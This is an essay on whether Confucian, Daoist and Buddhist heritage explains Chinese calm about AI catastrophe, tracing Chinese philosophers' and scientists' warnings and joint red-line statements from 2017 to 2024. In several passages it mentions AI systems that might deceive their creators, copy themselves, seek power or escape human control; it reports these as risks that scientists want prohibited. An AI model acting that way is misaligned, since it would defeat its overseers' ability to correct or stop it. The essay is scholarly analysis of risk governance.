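# Does East Asian culture suppress concern about AI catastrophe? The evidence from China

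## The claim about East Asian culture, and what China can show about it

Some writers hold that East Asian societies worry less than Western ones about AI catastrophe because of their Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* draws on all three to explain why there has been "much less panic" about AI in China than in the West. A commentary in Asia Times contrasts Chinese pragmatism with Western paranoia and attributes the difference more to civilization than to ideology.

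China is the natural place to test this explanation, because Chinese officials now write about the danger that people lose control of AI systems. The record starts in 2017. Chinese scientists signed joint warnings with Western colleagues from October 2023, national standards-writers took up self-replicating AI in 2024, and a national AI safety association followed in February 2025. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Carnegie Council podcast from May 2024, said in its introduction that AI safety work in China was much further along than people generally appreciate.

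China's cultural heritage hardly changed in those years. It may never have suppressed concern as strongly as some writers suppose, or it may have done so until something stronger overcame its effect. The official texts may also reflect something other than worry.

### Terms

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of a society or human extinction. It excludes unemployment, deepfakes and biased algorithms, so a Chinese regulator's concern about deepfakes is not evidence for or against the cultural explanation.

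Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. People also use the Chinese word more broadly, for political and technical control in general. An official who asks for "controllable" AI may be thinking of a chatbot that produces banned political content. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a standard that covers both kinds of control. In it, TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, urges caution with models that can deceive humans or copy themselves, and also forbids content that violates "core Socialist values".

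The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models in the world at a given date. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier, including loss of control. China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all nominated members of the panel that advised on the report, so these ideas are at least familiar to governments in the region.

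Outsiders can observe frontier-risk engagement, but nobody can observe concern directly. Frontier-risk engagement means visible activity on the dangers of the most capable models: signed statements, official texts, tests, commitments and institutions. Either engagement or concern can exist without the other, which is much of the reason the Chinese record is hard to interpret.

A Confucian-heritage society is one whose institutions and moral ideas Confucianism helped shape, such as China, Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore. The label refers to a society's history, so it applies to both one-party states and democracies, regardless of how many people there read Confucius today. The cultural explanation is the view that inherited traditions of thought account for how much a society worries about AI catastrophe.

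### Three versions of the explanation

People who offer the cultural explanation seldom specify how much they want it to explain. It comes in at least three strengths:

- The strong claim: East Asian heritage prevents serious concern about AI catastrophe.
- The moderate claim: East Asian heritage lowers the level of concern, other things being equal.
- The claim about form: heritage shapes how people express concern, and leaves the amount of it alone.

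Song writes that tradition "probably" contributes to the calm, which is closer to the moderate claim. The three versions of the claim lead to different expectations about scientists, officials, AI labs and the public.

| | Strong claim | Moderate claim | Claim about form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Hardly any senior scientist in China warns of catastrophe | Some do, but a smaller share than among Western scientists in similar positions | As many do as elsewhere, with arguments about harmony, coexistence or moral self-cultivation |
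| Officials | Regulators leave loss of control out, or mention it as an empty formula | Regulators take it up later, or give it less weight, than governments facing the same technology | Regulators give it equal weight, in the language of social order and the duties of the state |
| Labs | Labs skip tests for catastrophic dangers even at the frontier | Labs test and publish less than foreign labs with equally capable models | Labs do comparable work under other names, or through other channels |
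| Public | Surveys find almost nobody who fears catastrophe | Fewer people fear it than in countries with similar incomes and similar experience of AI | Similar numbers fear it, but the wording of the question changes the answers more |

The middle column is the hardest to check because every cell in it contains a comparison with someone "similar". A Chinese lab that publishes fewer safety tests than the leading American lab supports the moderate claim only if the two have similar model capabilities, budgets and legal duties. Otherwise, differences in those conditions could explain the gap as well as culture could.

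The claim about form has a different weakness, which is that almost any evidence can be made to fit it. The best theoretical support for the claim comes from Acemoglu and Robinson (2024), in *Culture, Institutions and Social Equilibria*. They treat culture as a stock of ideas from which people choose when they need to justify something, whereas many economists and political scientists treat it as a stable, coherent set of values that steers behavior. (The sociologist Ann Swidler called this stock a "toolkit".) A society's "culture set" consists of slow-changing attributes, which in Confucian culture include hierarchy, ritual, lineage and the Way. People can combine these attributes into many different "configurations". Acemoglu and Robinson consider Confucian culture fluid because its attributes are so abstract. For example, a defender of emperors can cite the passage in the *Analects*, the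 collected sayings of Confucius, in which commoners do not debate government when the Way prevails. A Taiwanese democrat can cite another passage, in which a state that has lost the people's confidence cannot stand.

Cultural heritage seems to leave attitudes to machines just as open. An excerpt from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, published by Big Think (2025), describes Daoist classics that warn against "clever machines" and Buddhists who were among the earliest adopters of printing. If the same heritage can justify both alarm and calm, knowing the heritage is not enough to predict which a society will show. This weakens the theoretical case for the strong claim, even before considering evidence about AI. The excerpt also warns that talk of a natural Chinese sympathy with AI can serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

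It also means that anyone who defends the claim about form should say in advance what would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a good theory rules things out, and that the more it rules out the better. One example of counterevidence would be a body of warnings, written by Chinese authors for Chinese readers, that nobody could tell from translations of Western ones. Joint statements are poor material for this test because Chinese and Western signatories sign the same text.

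### What a single country can refute

The claim that heritage "prevents" serious concern implies that the concern is absent wherever the heritage is present, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. Levy argues in *Case Studies*, a review of case-study methods in political science, that even a single case can falsify a claim that one condition is sufficient for an outcome, if measurement error is low. By "falsify" he means greatly reduce confidence in the claim, which is a sensible standard for social science.

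The standard example is Arend Lijphart's study of the Netherlands. An older theory held that a country can be politically stable only if it is fairly homogeneous, or if its social divisions cut across one another so that no two camps oppose each other on every issue. Dutch social divisions reinforced one another, yet the Dutch lived in peace. In *Case Study Research*, Gerring (2007) uses this example to show how one well-chosen case can challenge a theory, then lists ways to defend the theory. It may still hold on average, without exception in a smaller group of countries, or only for some kinds of division.

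A defender of the strong claim can weaken it in the same ways. They might say that heritage lowers concern on average, which is the moderate claim. Or they might say that it prevents concern in Japan but not in China, or among the public but not among officials. These are all respectable positions, but adopting any of them means giving up the strong claim.

Gerring points out that background causes are irrelevant when the aim is to refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Even if Chinese scientists became worried only because they talked to Western colleagues, or because their government encouraged it, their heritage would still not have prevented the worry.

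The exception has to be clear, which requires sustained concern about catastrophe, as defined above, among people of some standing. A lone professor with eccentric views would not be enough, because the claim is about a society. An official who said "controllable" but meant censorship would not count either.

No number of such exceptions can refute the moderate claim that the culture lowers concern, because that claim is about how much concern there is. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese, starting from the term for artificial general intelligence and moving on to words such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They did not set out to describe the debate over how likely those risks are, and they say the search was not comprehensive. Their collection can establish that Chinese experts voice such fears, which bears on whether the culture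 prevents concern, but not how common the fears are, which we would need to know to judge whether the culture lowers concern.

### A constant cause and a changing outcome

A little algebra shows what change over time can reveal. Let *C* be the level of concern in a given year, *H* the strength of the heritage, and *X* everything relevant that moves, such as how capable the country's own models are. If heritage simply subtracts from concern, then

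*C* = *a* + *bX* − *hH*

where *a* is a baseline, *b* measures how strongly *X* raises concern, and *h* how strongly heritage lowers it. Now compare 2017 with 2026. *H* is the same in both years, so the term *hH* cancels, and the whole change in concern equals *b* times the change in *X*. A rise in Chinese concern therefore has to come from something other than heritage. But the rise reveals nothing about the size of *h*, which could be zero or large.

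Heritage might also work as a brake, so that people respond less to each new development:

*C* = *a* + (*b* − *kH*)*X*

Here *k* measures the strength of the brake. Concern still rises with *X*, but more slowly than it would elsewhere. A constant cause can therefore weaken or delay a change that it cannot start. The Chinese record alone will not separate *b* from *kH*, so a researcher needs a second society, with a different heritage but the same change in *X*, to detect the brake.

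Levy supports both points. He writes that following one state over time is attractive because its political culture, structure and history change very slowly if at all, and the comparison rules out unchanging factors as explanations of the change. He adds that such comparisons can mislead when causes interact, as they would if culture acted as a brake on concern.

Acemoglu and Robinson would accept that the culture set China inherited is constant, or nearly so, but in their account its configuration can change sharply within a few years as people recombine old ideas. On their view, Chinese culture in 2026 might differ in relevant ways from Chinese culture in 2017. Yet in their examples such changes usually follow political or economic upheaval, so the upheaval explains the timing. In Werlin and Eckstein (1990), Herbert Werlin argued that political engineering accounts for transformations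 in political life more than cultural change does, and Harry Eckstein replied that culture shapes the methods of political engineering too. Even on Eckstein's view, a constant heritage would mostly affect how a change happens, and something else would have to explain why it happened in 2023 and not in 2018.

Other proposed causes include how far a country's labs are from the frontier, the government's wish for growth and parity with the United States, and the state's interest in controlling technology and speech. People also point to contact with foreign researchers and to the optimism of those who have seen technology improve their lives within a generation.

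### Is China an easy test or a hard one?

In a 1975 essay Eckstein, the same political scientist, introduced the "crucial case", the best-known tool for studying single cases. Gerring explains that the weaker and more common version sorts cases by what a researcher would expect before looking. In a most-likely case, everything else favors the outcome the theory predicts, so the test is easy and failing it is strong evidence against the theory. In a least-likely case, everything else points the other way, so the test is hard and passing it is strong evidence for the theory. Levy calls this second inference the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York, because a theory that can make it there can make it anywhere. Passing an easy test or failing a hard one should change a researcher's confidence in the theory only a little.

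An example with invented numbers shows the asymmetry. A country whose labs are years behind the frontier might stay calm with probability 0.95 if heritage lowers concern and 0.85 if heritage has no effect. Calm is likely either way, so seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the moderate claim by only about 1.1 (0.95/0.85), while seeing concern would cut them to a third (0.05/0.15). For a country at the frontier, the two probabilities of calm might be, say, 0.6 and 0.2. Calm would then triple the odds (0.6/0.2), while concern would only halve them (0.4/0.8).

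Calm about AI in China supports the cultural explanation more strongly in some years, and among some groups, than in others. While Chinese labs trailed well behind, there were plenty of other reasons for calm, so calm in that period is weak evidence. As the labs approached the frontier, continued calm would have been stronger evidence. Calm among officials would also be strong evidence, because a state that closely regulates whatever might disturb public order would probably write rules about dangerous AI under any cultural heritage. Calm among the public is weaker evidence, because their experience of rapid improvement could also explain it. These differences matter only for the moderate claim. The strong claim leaves almost no room for serious concern in any period, so a clear exception counts equally against it whenever it occurs.

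Confucianism and Daoism began in China, and Acemoglu and Robinson note that President Xi often appeals to Confucian ideas to justify his authority. China should therefore be close to an ideal place to find the effect that the cultural explanation predicts. A defender of that explanation could answer that decades of Marxist education diluted the tradition and that Korea or Taiwan preserves it better. That may be right, but the argument is more convincing if made before seeing the Chinese results.

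Rohlfing describes Beach and Pedersen's argument that the labels "most likely" and "least likely" make no sense when a researcher is tracing a mechanism. Classifying China as an easy or hard case helps to weigh an outcome, but showing whether Confucian ideas influenced a particular regulation requires evidence about the people who drafted it.

### Statements, costly acts, and whose worry they reveal

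Signing a declaration takes a minute, and people may do it because they are afraid, because a colleague asked, or because they want a seat at the next meeting. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes experts who "sign declarations, then watch the world return to fierce competition". An act that requires some sacrifice is better evidence of concern, since people who don't care will rarely do it.

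CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in 2023. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down, and it distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands: a public commitment, for instance to test models, that would embarrass whoever broke it.
- Sunk costs: money or effort spent at the outset, such as licensing rules or test facilities.
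- Installment costs: a price that continues into the future, such as regular verification or an account of the AI chips in data centers.
- Reducible costs: an initial outlay that the sender can partly earn back, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

A public promise is weak evidence of sincerity unless breaking it would hurt whoever made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against the survival of other countries. Two of the difficulties it discusses also apply to AI labs' promises of caution. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has raised the stakes, and the people who made a promise may be replaced or change their aims before it has to be kept. A lab that pledges caution while it trails the frontier has given up little so far. We will learn more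 from what it does when caution would mean losing a lead or delaying a release.

An expensive action does not by itself show what somebody was afraid of. A government might pay for a licensing system purely to police speech. Nor does a lack of spending show a lack of concern, because a lab that is short of chips may worry a good deal and still run few tests. The most informative actions are both expensive and specific, such as delaying a model because it gave useful help with a biological weapon. Sincere and sustained warnings from senior people would be enough to contradict the strong claim, even if those people gave up nothing by speaking. Expense matters much more for the moderate claim.

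It also matters whose concern a document records. The Chinese government, scientists and companies have different reasons to speak. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on the views of three prominent researchers, notes that Beijing's bureaucrats do not fully drive or control Chinese companies. They have even less control over what the public feels. A small group of officials and advisers drafts a safety framework, perhaps out of fear, perhaps to gain a voice in international rule-making, and most citizens will never read it. Such a text is good evidence about officials, and since they grew up with the same heritage as everyone else, it can count against the strong claim in their case. But the cultural explanation is largely about what ordinary people inherit, and official texts are poor evidence of that. Surveys are better evidence, provided that respondents feel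 free to say what they think.

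## 2017 to 2022: Chinese calm explained by tradition

Bing Song, who directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research institute in Los Angeles, has made the fullest case for the cultural explanation. From late 2017 the center held seminars where Chinese AI scientists met philosophers who knew the Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist classics. The organizers asked them what human nature is, what ethics should govern relations between people and machines, and which values AI should learn. Seventeen thinkers contributed to the resulting book, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, which Citic Press published in Chinese in March 2020. An English edition followed in 2021.

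Song gave her explanation in the book's introduction and again in an essay for *Noema*, the institute's magazine. The book's press release credits Chinese traditions with a "huge impact" on how the country approaches AI threats, but Song is more careful in the essay.

### From the classics to calm

Song begins by arguing that none of the three traditions supports anthropocentrism, the view that reason and self-consciousness set humans above everything else. Classical Chinese thinkers spoke of a trinity of heaven, earth and man. The idea comes from the *I Ching* (*Book of Changes*), an ancient text that shaped both Confucianism and Daoism. In this view, humans belong to nature and flourish only if they follow its laws. Buddhists give humans even less priority, since they regard all sentient beings as equal.

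Song then moves from this to AI, which she says could be just another "super-being", because people have always lived with beings more capable than they are in some ways and Daoist teaching has many immortals. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as possible companions or friends. Song later proposed this herself, in a chapter that the Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations* describes.

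This might explain why someone would stay calm about AI surpassing humans. It is a much weaker explanation for calm about mass death or extinction, because people can object to dying without thinking that humans are special. A Buddhist who feels compassion for all sentient beings may even have more to worry about, since a disaster that killed most people could also kill many animals.

Song also says that the human-centered outlook is still prevalent in "rapidly industrializing China". If so, the classical teaching can explain the calm of philosophers who still hold it, but hardly that of engineers or the public. In *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, a companion piece to Song's essay, the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk similarly tells Gardels, the magazine's editor, that the old Asian worldview "has been lost where it originated". Gardels largely agrees, and blames a race to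 modernize that the Communist Party imported along with its Marxism.

Song's next argument is about change. She reads the *I Ching* as saying that the universe consists of constant change, whereas European thinkers looked for a static "being". She quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the book: "There is no situation without a way out." The Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi taught people to adapt to circumstances, and Buddhists hold that the world we perceive is impermanent. People with these habits of mind might well find the prospect of a machine age easier to accept. The argument works for unemployment or social upheaval, which people live through and adjust to, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to adjust.

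Song's last explanation is self-cultivation. Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists all hold that a good society starts with people who examine and restrain themselves. Many Chinese philosophers conclude that humans may be "the crux of the problem", and that only ethically reflective people can create morally sound AI. This is quite plausible as a description of how Chinese philosophers talk about AI, but it gives nobody a reason to be less afraid. It locates the danger in the makers rather than the machine, which a pessimist about human nature would find more frightening. The explanation therefore fits the claim about form better than the moderate claim.

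Song gives no survey or other measure showing that there was less panic in China. The seminars could not have provided one, because the organizers chose philosophers for their knowledge of the traditions and then asked questions that invited them to use it. The project is therefore an easy test for the cultural explanation, since Confucian and Daoist ideas should calm the people who study them professionally if they calm anyone.

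### The philosophers were not all calm

Yet Song reports a good deal of alarm in this group. Many of the philosophers feared that data manipulation and automation would erode human autonomy and free will, or that life would lose its purpose. The Confucians "seem to be the most alarmed", because robots that care for the elderly or replace relatives threaten the family bonds at the base of Confucian ethics.

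This alarm is about something other than catastrophe, so the finding does not refute the claim that tradition suppresses fear of catastrophe. A Confucian may object to a robot nursing an old man in place of his son even if the robot endangers no one. But the finding does count against the idea that people steeped in these traditions are at ease with intelligent machines in general, which Song's arguments about nature and change would lead us to expect.

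A more serious problem is that Song derives two opposite attitudes from the same premise. She writes that AI is not a "natural" development, so anyone who believes in the unity of humans and nature should want it guided and "sometimes suppressed", as many philosophers in China have been advocating. In the next paragraph, she uses the same belief to explain the lack of panic. This one essay therefore shows the flexibility that Acemoglu and Robinson find in Confucian culture.

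The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* reports on a workshop held with the University of Cambridge in August 2020, where the historian Zhang Baichun described how Mohist and Confucian as well as Daoist scholars distrusted new technology. Zhuangzi disapproved even of a device for drawing water from a well, because he thought that clever machines lead to scheming minds. At the same workshop Gai Fei, a specialist in Zhuangzi's philosophy, found reasons for calm in the tradition. Gods and spirits in Chinese myth mix with people and often help them, and Daoists believe that humans can become deities, so a superhuman AI need not be a rival.

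Zhang also pointed out that scholarly disdain did not effectively hold back Chinese inventors, who produced many new devices under the Han, Tang, Northern Song and Yuan dynasties. Song, who was present, summed up his point: ancient China's philosophies did not seem to inhibit its technologies. If so, it is unclear why they would have much influence on how modern engineers feel about AI. The workshop report adds that Chinese attitudes to AI often resemble the Western picture of master and slave, which it attributes to 150 years of imported ideas.

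### Doubt about what machines can do

Song briefly mentions another reason for the calm, which is that many Chinese philosophers were "simply not convinced" that machine intelligence would exceed that of humans. She lists this among the effects of tradition, but it is a belief about whether a catastrophe could happen, while the rest of her argument is about values, which determine how bad one would be. A sufficiently capable machine would disprove that belief, but not the view that humans rank no higher than other beings.

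Let *p* be the probability someone assigns to machines surpassing humans, and *q* the probability they assign to catastrophe if that happens. Their probability of catastrophe by this route is *pq*. Suppose a skeptic has *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.5, while a believer in harmony with AI has *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.02. Both put the risk at 1% and would seem equally calm. If AI then improves until both put *p* at 0.8, the skeptic's estimate jumps to 40%, but the believer's rises only to 1.6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why calm based on doubt about AI's capability can disappear as AI improves, and why nobody could tell the two kinds of calm apart while AI was weak.

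A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that tradition produced the doubt as well. Confucians define a person through relationships with other people, and someone who thinks this way may find it hard to believe that a machine could equal a human. Even if so, tradition would only delay concern until the evidence became hard to ignore.

Scientists had their own reasons for doubt. *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Weijie Zhao, 2022) records a discussion among Chinese computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists. Lin Huimin, the chair, said that computers can do only what humans instruct them to do, and that only humans can write programs because programming takes creativity. Language models now write working programs from descriptions in ordinary language, which weakens his argument. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that an AI with the whole of human intelligence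 was "neither possible nor necessary", and that specialized systems were enough. Tan was an influential skeptic who lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a translation of that lecture.

The philosophers had reached a similar view in their seminars. The Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, a report on an early workshop in Beijing, states as fact that AI cannot threaten human existence "for now", but also describes the speed of its development as frightening. People who reason this way are calm about present AI but have not ruled out danger from later systems.

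### The same claim about Japan

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made a similar argument about Japan in *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* (2018). In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits live in rocks, tools and homes, and humans are not particularly special. Ito recalls a Japanese professor who used this in the late 1980s to explain why factory workers treated a robot as a colleague, complete with a cap and a name. He also suggests a possible historical cause that Song does not mention. Western societies practiced slavery on an industrial scale, and their rulers feared that the oppressed would overthrow them. Ito wonders whether this fear now feeds the fear of robots.

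Scholars call the supposed Japanese attitude "techno-animism", and several of them doubt that it exists in the form its admirers describe. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), finds the idea in a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Umesao Tadao to an industrial design congress in Kyoto. Kureha distinguishes believing that an object has a soul from being friendly towards it, two attitudes that advocates of techno-animism treat as one. Japanese students are more likely than European or American students to say that objects can have souls, which gives the theory some support. The evidence on friendliness is poor. In a seven-country survey from 2007, Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots, and the Japanese were less positive than expected. Another study found Japanese university teachers more favorable than American ones on a questionnaire, but a test of automatic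 associations showed no difference.

Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, disputes the history behind the theory. Very little is known about early Shinto, and the gentle nature religion in these accounts owes much to Japanese intellectuals from the 1970s to the 1990s. Japanese factories widely held ceremonies to consecrate their robots in the early 1980s, then dropped them as robots became common, which suggests that novelty mattered more than any ancient belief. Gygi argues that the theory reproduces the Japanese government's attempt to brand the country as a "robot kingdom". He quotes the anthropologist Katsuno Hirofumi, who describes state and industry using an "invented tradition" of humanoid robots to renew Japan's image as the home of future robotics. The theory may still be true, but this branding gives people a reason to repeat it without checking. The same caution applies to later claims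 about China, such as the argument in Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) that the country's Confucian and Daoist heritage prepares it to steer superintelligence. Studies of friendliness to robots also reveal little about fear of catastrophe, since someone can be fond of a robot dog and still worry about extinction.

### Chinese warnings before 2023

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who contributed to Song's book, was already writing about extinction. His chapter's title describes endless technological progress as a possible "dangerous gamble". Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, had devoted an issue of his newsletter to an earlier essay by Zhao. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the Western debate. A professor of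 political philosophy told Ding that Zhao was very influential in China.

In that essay Zhao discussed four near-term problems: the choices of self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons. He treated superintelligence separately, as an existential risk, and set conditions for making it safe. Humans and machines would need almost unlimited energy, so that they did not compete for it. A superintelligence should contain a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to alter its own program. The world would also need a new political order, which Zhao calls *tianxia* ("all under heaven").

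Zhao expanded the argument in a 2022 book. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Xuejian Zhou's review of the book, explains that Zhao sees the danger in self-consciousness, which would allow a machine to rewrite its programs for its own benefit. Today's AI cannot do this, so he considers it safe however well it performs. This concern is narrower than the usual worry about loss of control, since a system might escape human correction without being conscious. Still, Zhao is writing about the end of human existence, and he thinks that only a *tianxia* system, with authority over the whole world, could manage the risk.

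Zhao's use of the *I Ching* is especially awkward for Song's argument. Song finds an acceptance of change in the text, which she thinks helps explain the calm. Zhao takes the principle of *shengsheng*, the continued flourishing of life, from the same text and infers that nobody should develop technology capable of destroying the species or civilization. He thinks the only sure protection is to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Li Chenyang drew on the same traditions for a chapter in the same book but reached a very different conclusion. He wrote about AI and "the end of humanity", by which he means the end of our claim to be unique, and he thinks people should celebrate that end.

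Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, combined the two attitudes. His chapter is about building a harmonious society of humans and AI. He also helped draft the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which call for continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey from mid-2021 in which most respondents expected strong AI to pose an existential risk, and most also thought it could coexist harmoniously with humans. The hope for harmony often cited to explain Chinese calm evidently does not rule out fear of AI.

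Computer scientists were also discussing the subject. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a machine "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human one. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that he hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In early 2018 Huang and Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published opposing articles on strong AI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. In the discussion that Weijie Zhao recorded in 2022, Zhou saw no need to create conscious machines, which might disobey humans "or even take the place of human beings on this planet".

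The most systematic text of the period is a technical paper. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"), warn that humanity may face major safety risks once AGI arrives. They identify three sources of danger:

- models that nobody can interpret
- unreliable algorithms and hardware
- an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control

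The paper proposes assessing an AGI by its capabilities, motives and behavior. It recommends that developers make models interpretable and strictly limit the system's basic values during research, then select its motives and give it human values once it is in use. It also calls for international cooperation. Its seven authors included Huang and Gao Wen, who had lectured China's Politburo on AI in 2018.

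Little in this summary is recognizably Confucian or Daoist. "Motivation selection" is a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the paper cites, and the post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that the three sources of danger roughly match categories from Western safety research. Zhao's *tianxia* fits the claim about form, but this paper is evidence against that claim, at least for engineers. The post also describes the paper as rambling and confused. The paper uses "consciousness" both for a human-like ability to learn efficiently and for a tendency to evade control. It also recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, then says reproducing those values would be extremely difficult. The paper is evidence of interest in the problem, but not of a research program with much chance of solving it.

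Other warnings from these years concerned dangers short of catastrophe. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, told a conference in Wuzhen that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks that are hard to control, and to dangers such as deepfake fraud. He dismissed the risk that someone would use AI to create weapons. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he had a commercial reason to emphasize the problem.

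### How uniform was the calm?

Official documents from the period mention danger without dwelling on catastrophe. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The council also warned of effects on employment, privacy, social ethics and international norms, and wanted AI to remain safe, reliable and controllable. A leading Chinese think tank wrote in an AI security white paper, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), that people have been "very concerned" about security and ethics in each wave of AI development. It gave examples from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. The think tank described this worry as a normal response to a new technology and did not suggest that China was exempt.

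These writings are hard to reconcile with the strong claim. A prominent philosopher wrote about extinction repeatedly, and senior computer scientists put their names to a paper on the dangers of AGI. But they thought the danger was far off. Huang expected AGI around 2045, and Zhao thought AI would remain harmless until somebody worked out how to make it self-aware. A defender of the strong claim might say this was speculation about a distant future and hardly counts as serious concern.

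The moderate claim is easier to reconcile with this evidence. Concern may well have been rarer in China than in the West, but many Western researchers also dismissed the danger in those years, and Chinese labs were still behind the world's leading labs.

Some of the apparent calm may also be due to how little of the Chinese discussion foreigners could read. Song complains that few of the Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI's threats had reached Western-language media. Ding was irritated by the claim that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics and called it a "fiction". Zhao's essay was available in Chinese, but Ding, who specialized in Chinese writing on AI, had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay.

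## From 2023: Chinese scientists sign warnings of catastrophe

From 2023, foreigners could find Chinese warnings about AI without reading Chinese. That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names the three who signed: Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu; Xianyuan Zhan, also at Tsinghua; and Zeng Yi, who had helped draft the Beijing AI Principles.

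More than 370 people had signed by then, so the Chinese share was under 1%. That is weak evidence for the moderate claim, even though China has a far larger share of the world's AI researchers, because such lists tend to spread through the organizers' acquaintances and we don't know how many Chinese scientists saw this one and declined. Later signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include a fourth professor in Beijing. A 2024 copy of the list also has researchers at two Chinese companies, SenseTime and ByteDance, three professors at the Korean science university KAIST, the head of a Japanese AI company, and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister in 2023. So a few prominent people in at least four Confucian-heritage societies have signed a warning about extinction.

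Zeng had already signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and in July he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. MIRI, an American research institute that wants countries to coordinate on the dangers of AI, collects these and similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It chose them to show Chinese willingness to coordinate, so they aren't evidence of how common such views are. But they do show that Zeng remained concerned. In a 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants", although he had earlier written about a harmonious society of humans and AI.

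*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned in October 2023 of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control. Four of its authors worked in China: Ya-Qin Zhang; Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council; and Gao Qiqi, who taught at a university of political science and law. *Science* published the article in May 2024. Co-authoring a scientific article requires more commitment than signing a one-sentence statement, though the article does not show how much each author contributed.

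### Five meetings, from red lines to cyberattacks

In the same month Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The participants wrote that future systems might escape human control altogether, and that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register all models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centers and require independent audits. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its developers would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

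CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement in both languages. The Chinese version is, if anything, blunter, using 将 ("will") where the English has "may" in its warning that AI may pose an existential risk.

The British government's AI summit opened at Bletchley Park on November 1, and China's government signed the declaration there. Just before the summit, the press reported that several Chinese academics who were attending, including Yao, had signed a statement on existential risk. *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*, an online post that quotes one of these reports, lists their demands: registration, audits, shutdown procedures and devoting 30 percent of research spending to safety. The statement, which Bengio also signed, is almost certainly the Ditchley Park one, so it does not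 add a second set of Chinese signatures.

At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists set out the red lines they wanted. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. It also rules out systems that deceive their creators, carry out cyberattacks or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* quotes the signatories' warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". However, that account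 comes from FAR.AI, an American safety group whose chief executive signed the statement, and the officials may have been showing the usual politeness to eminent visitors.

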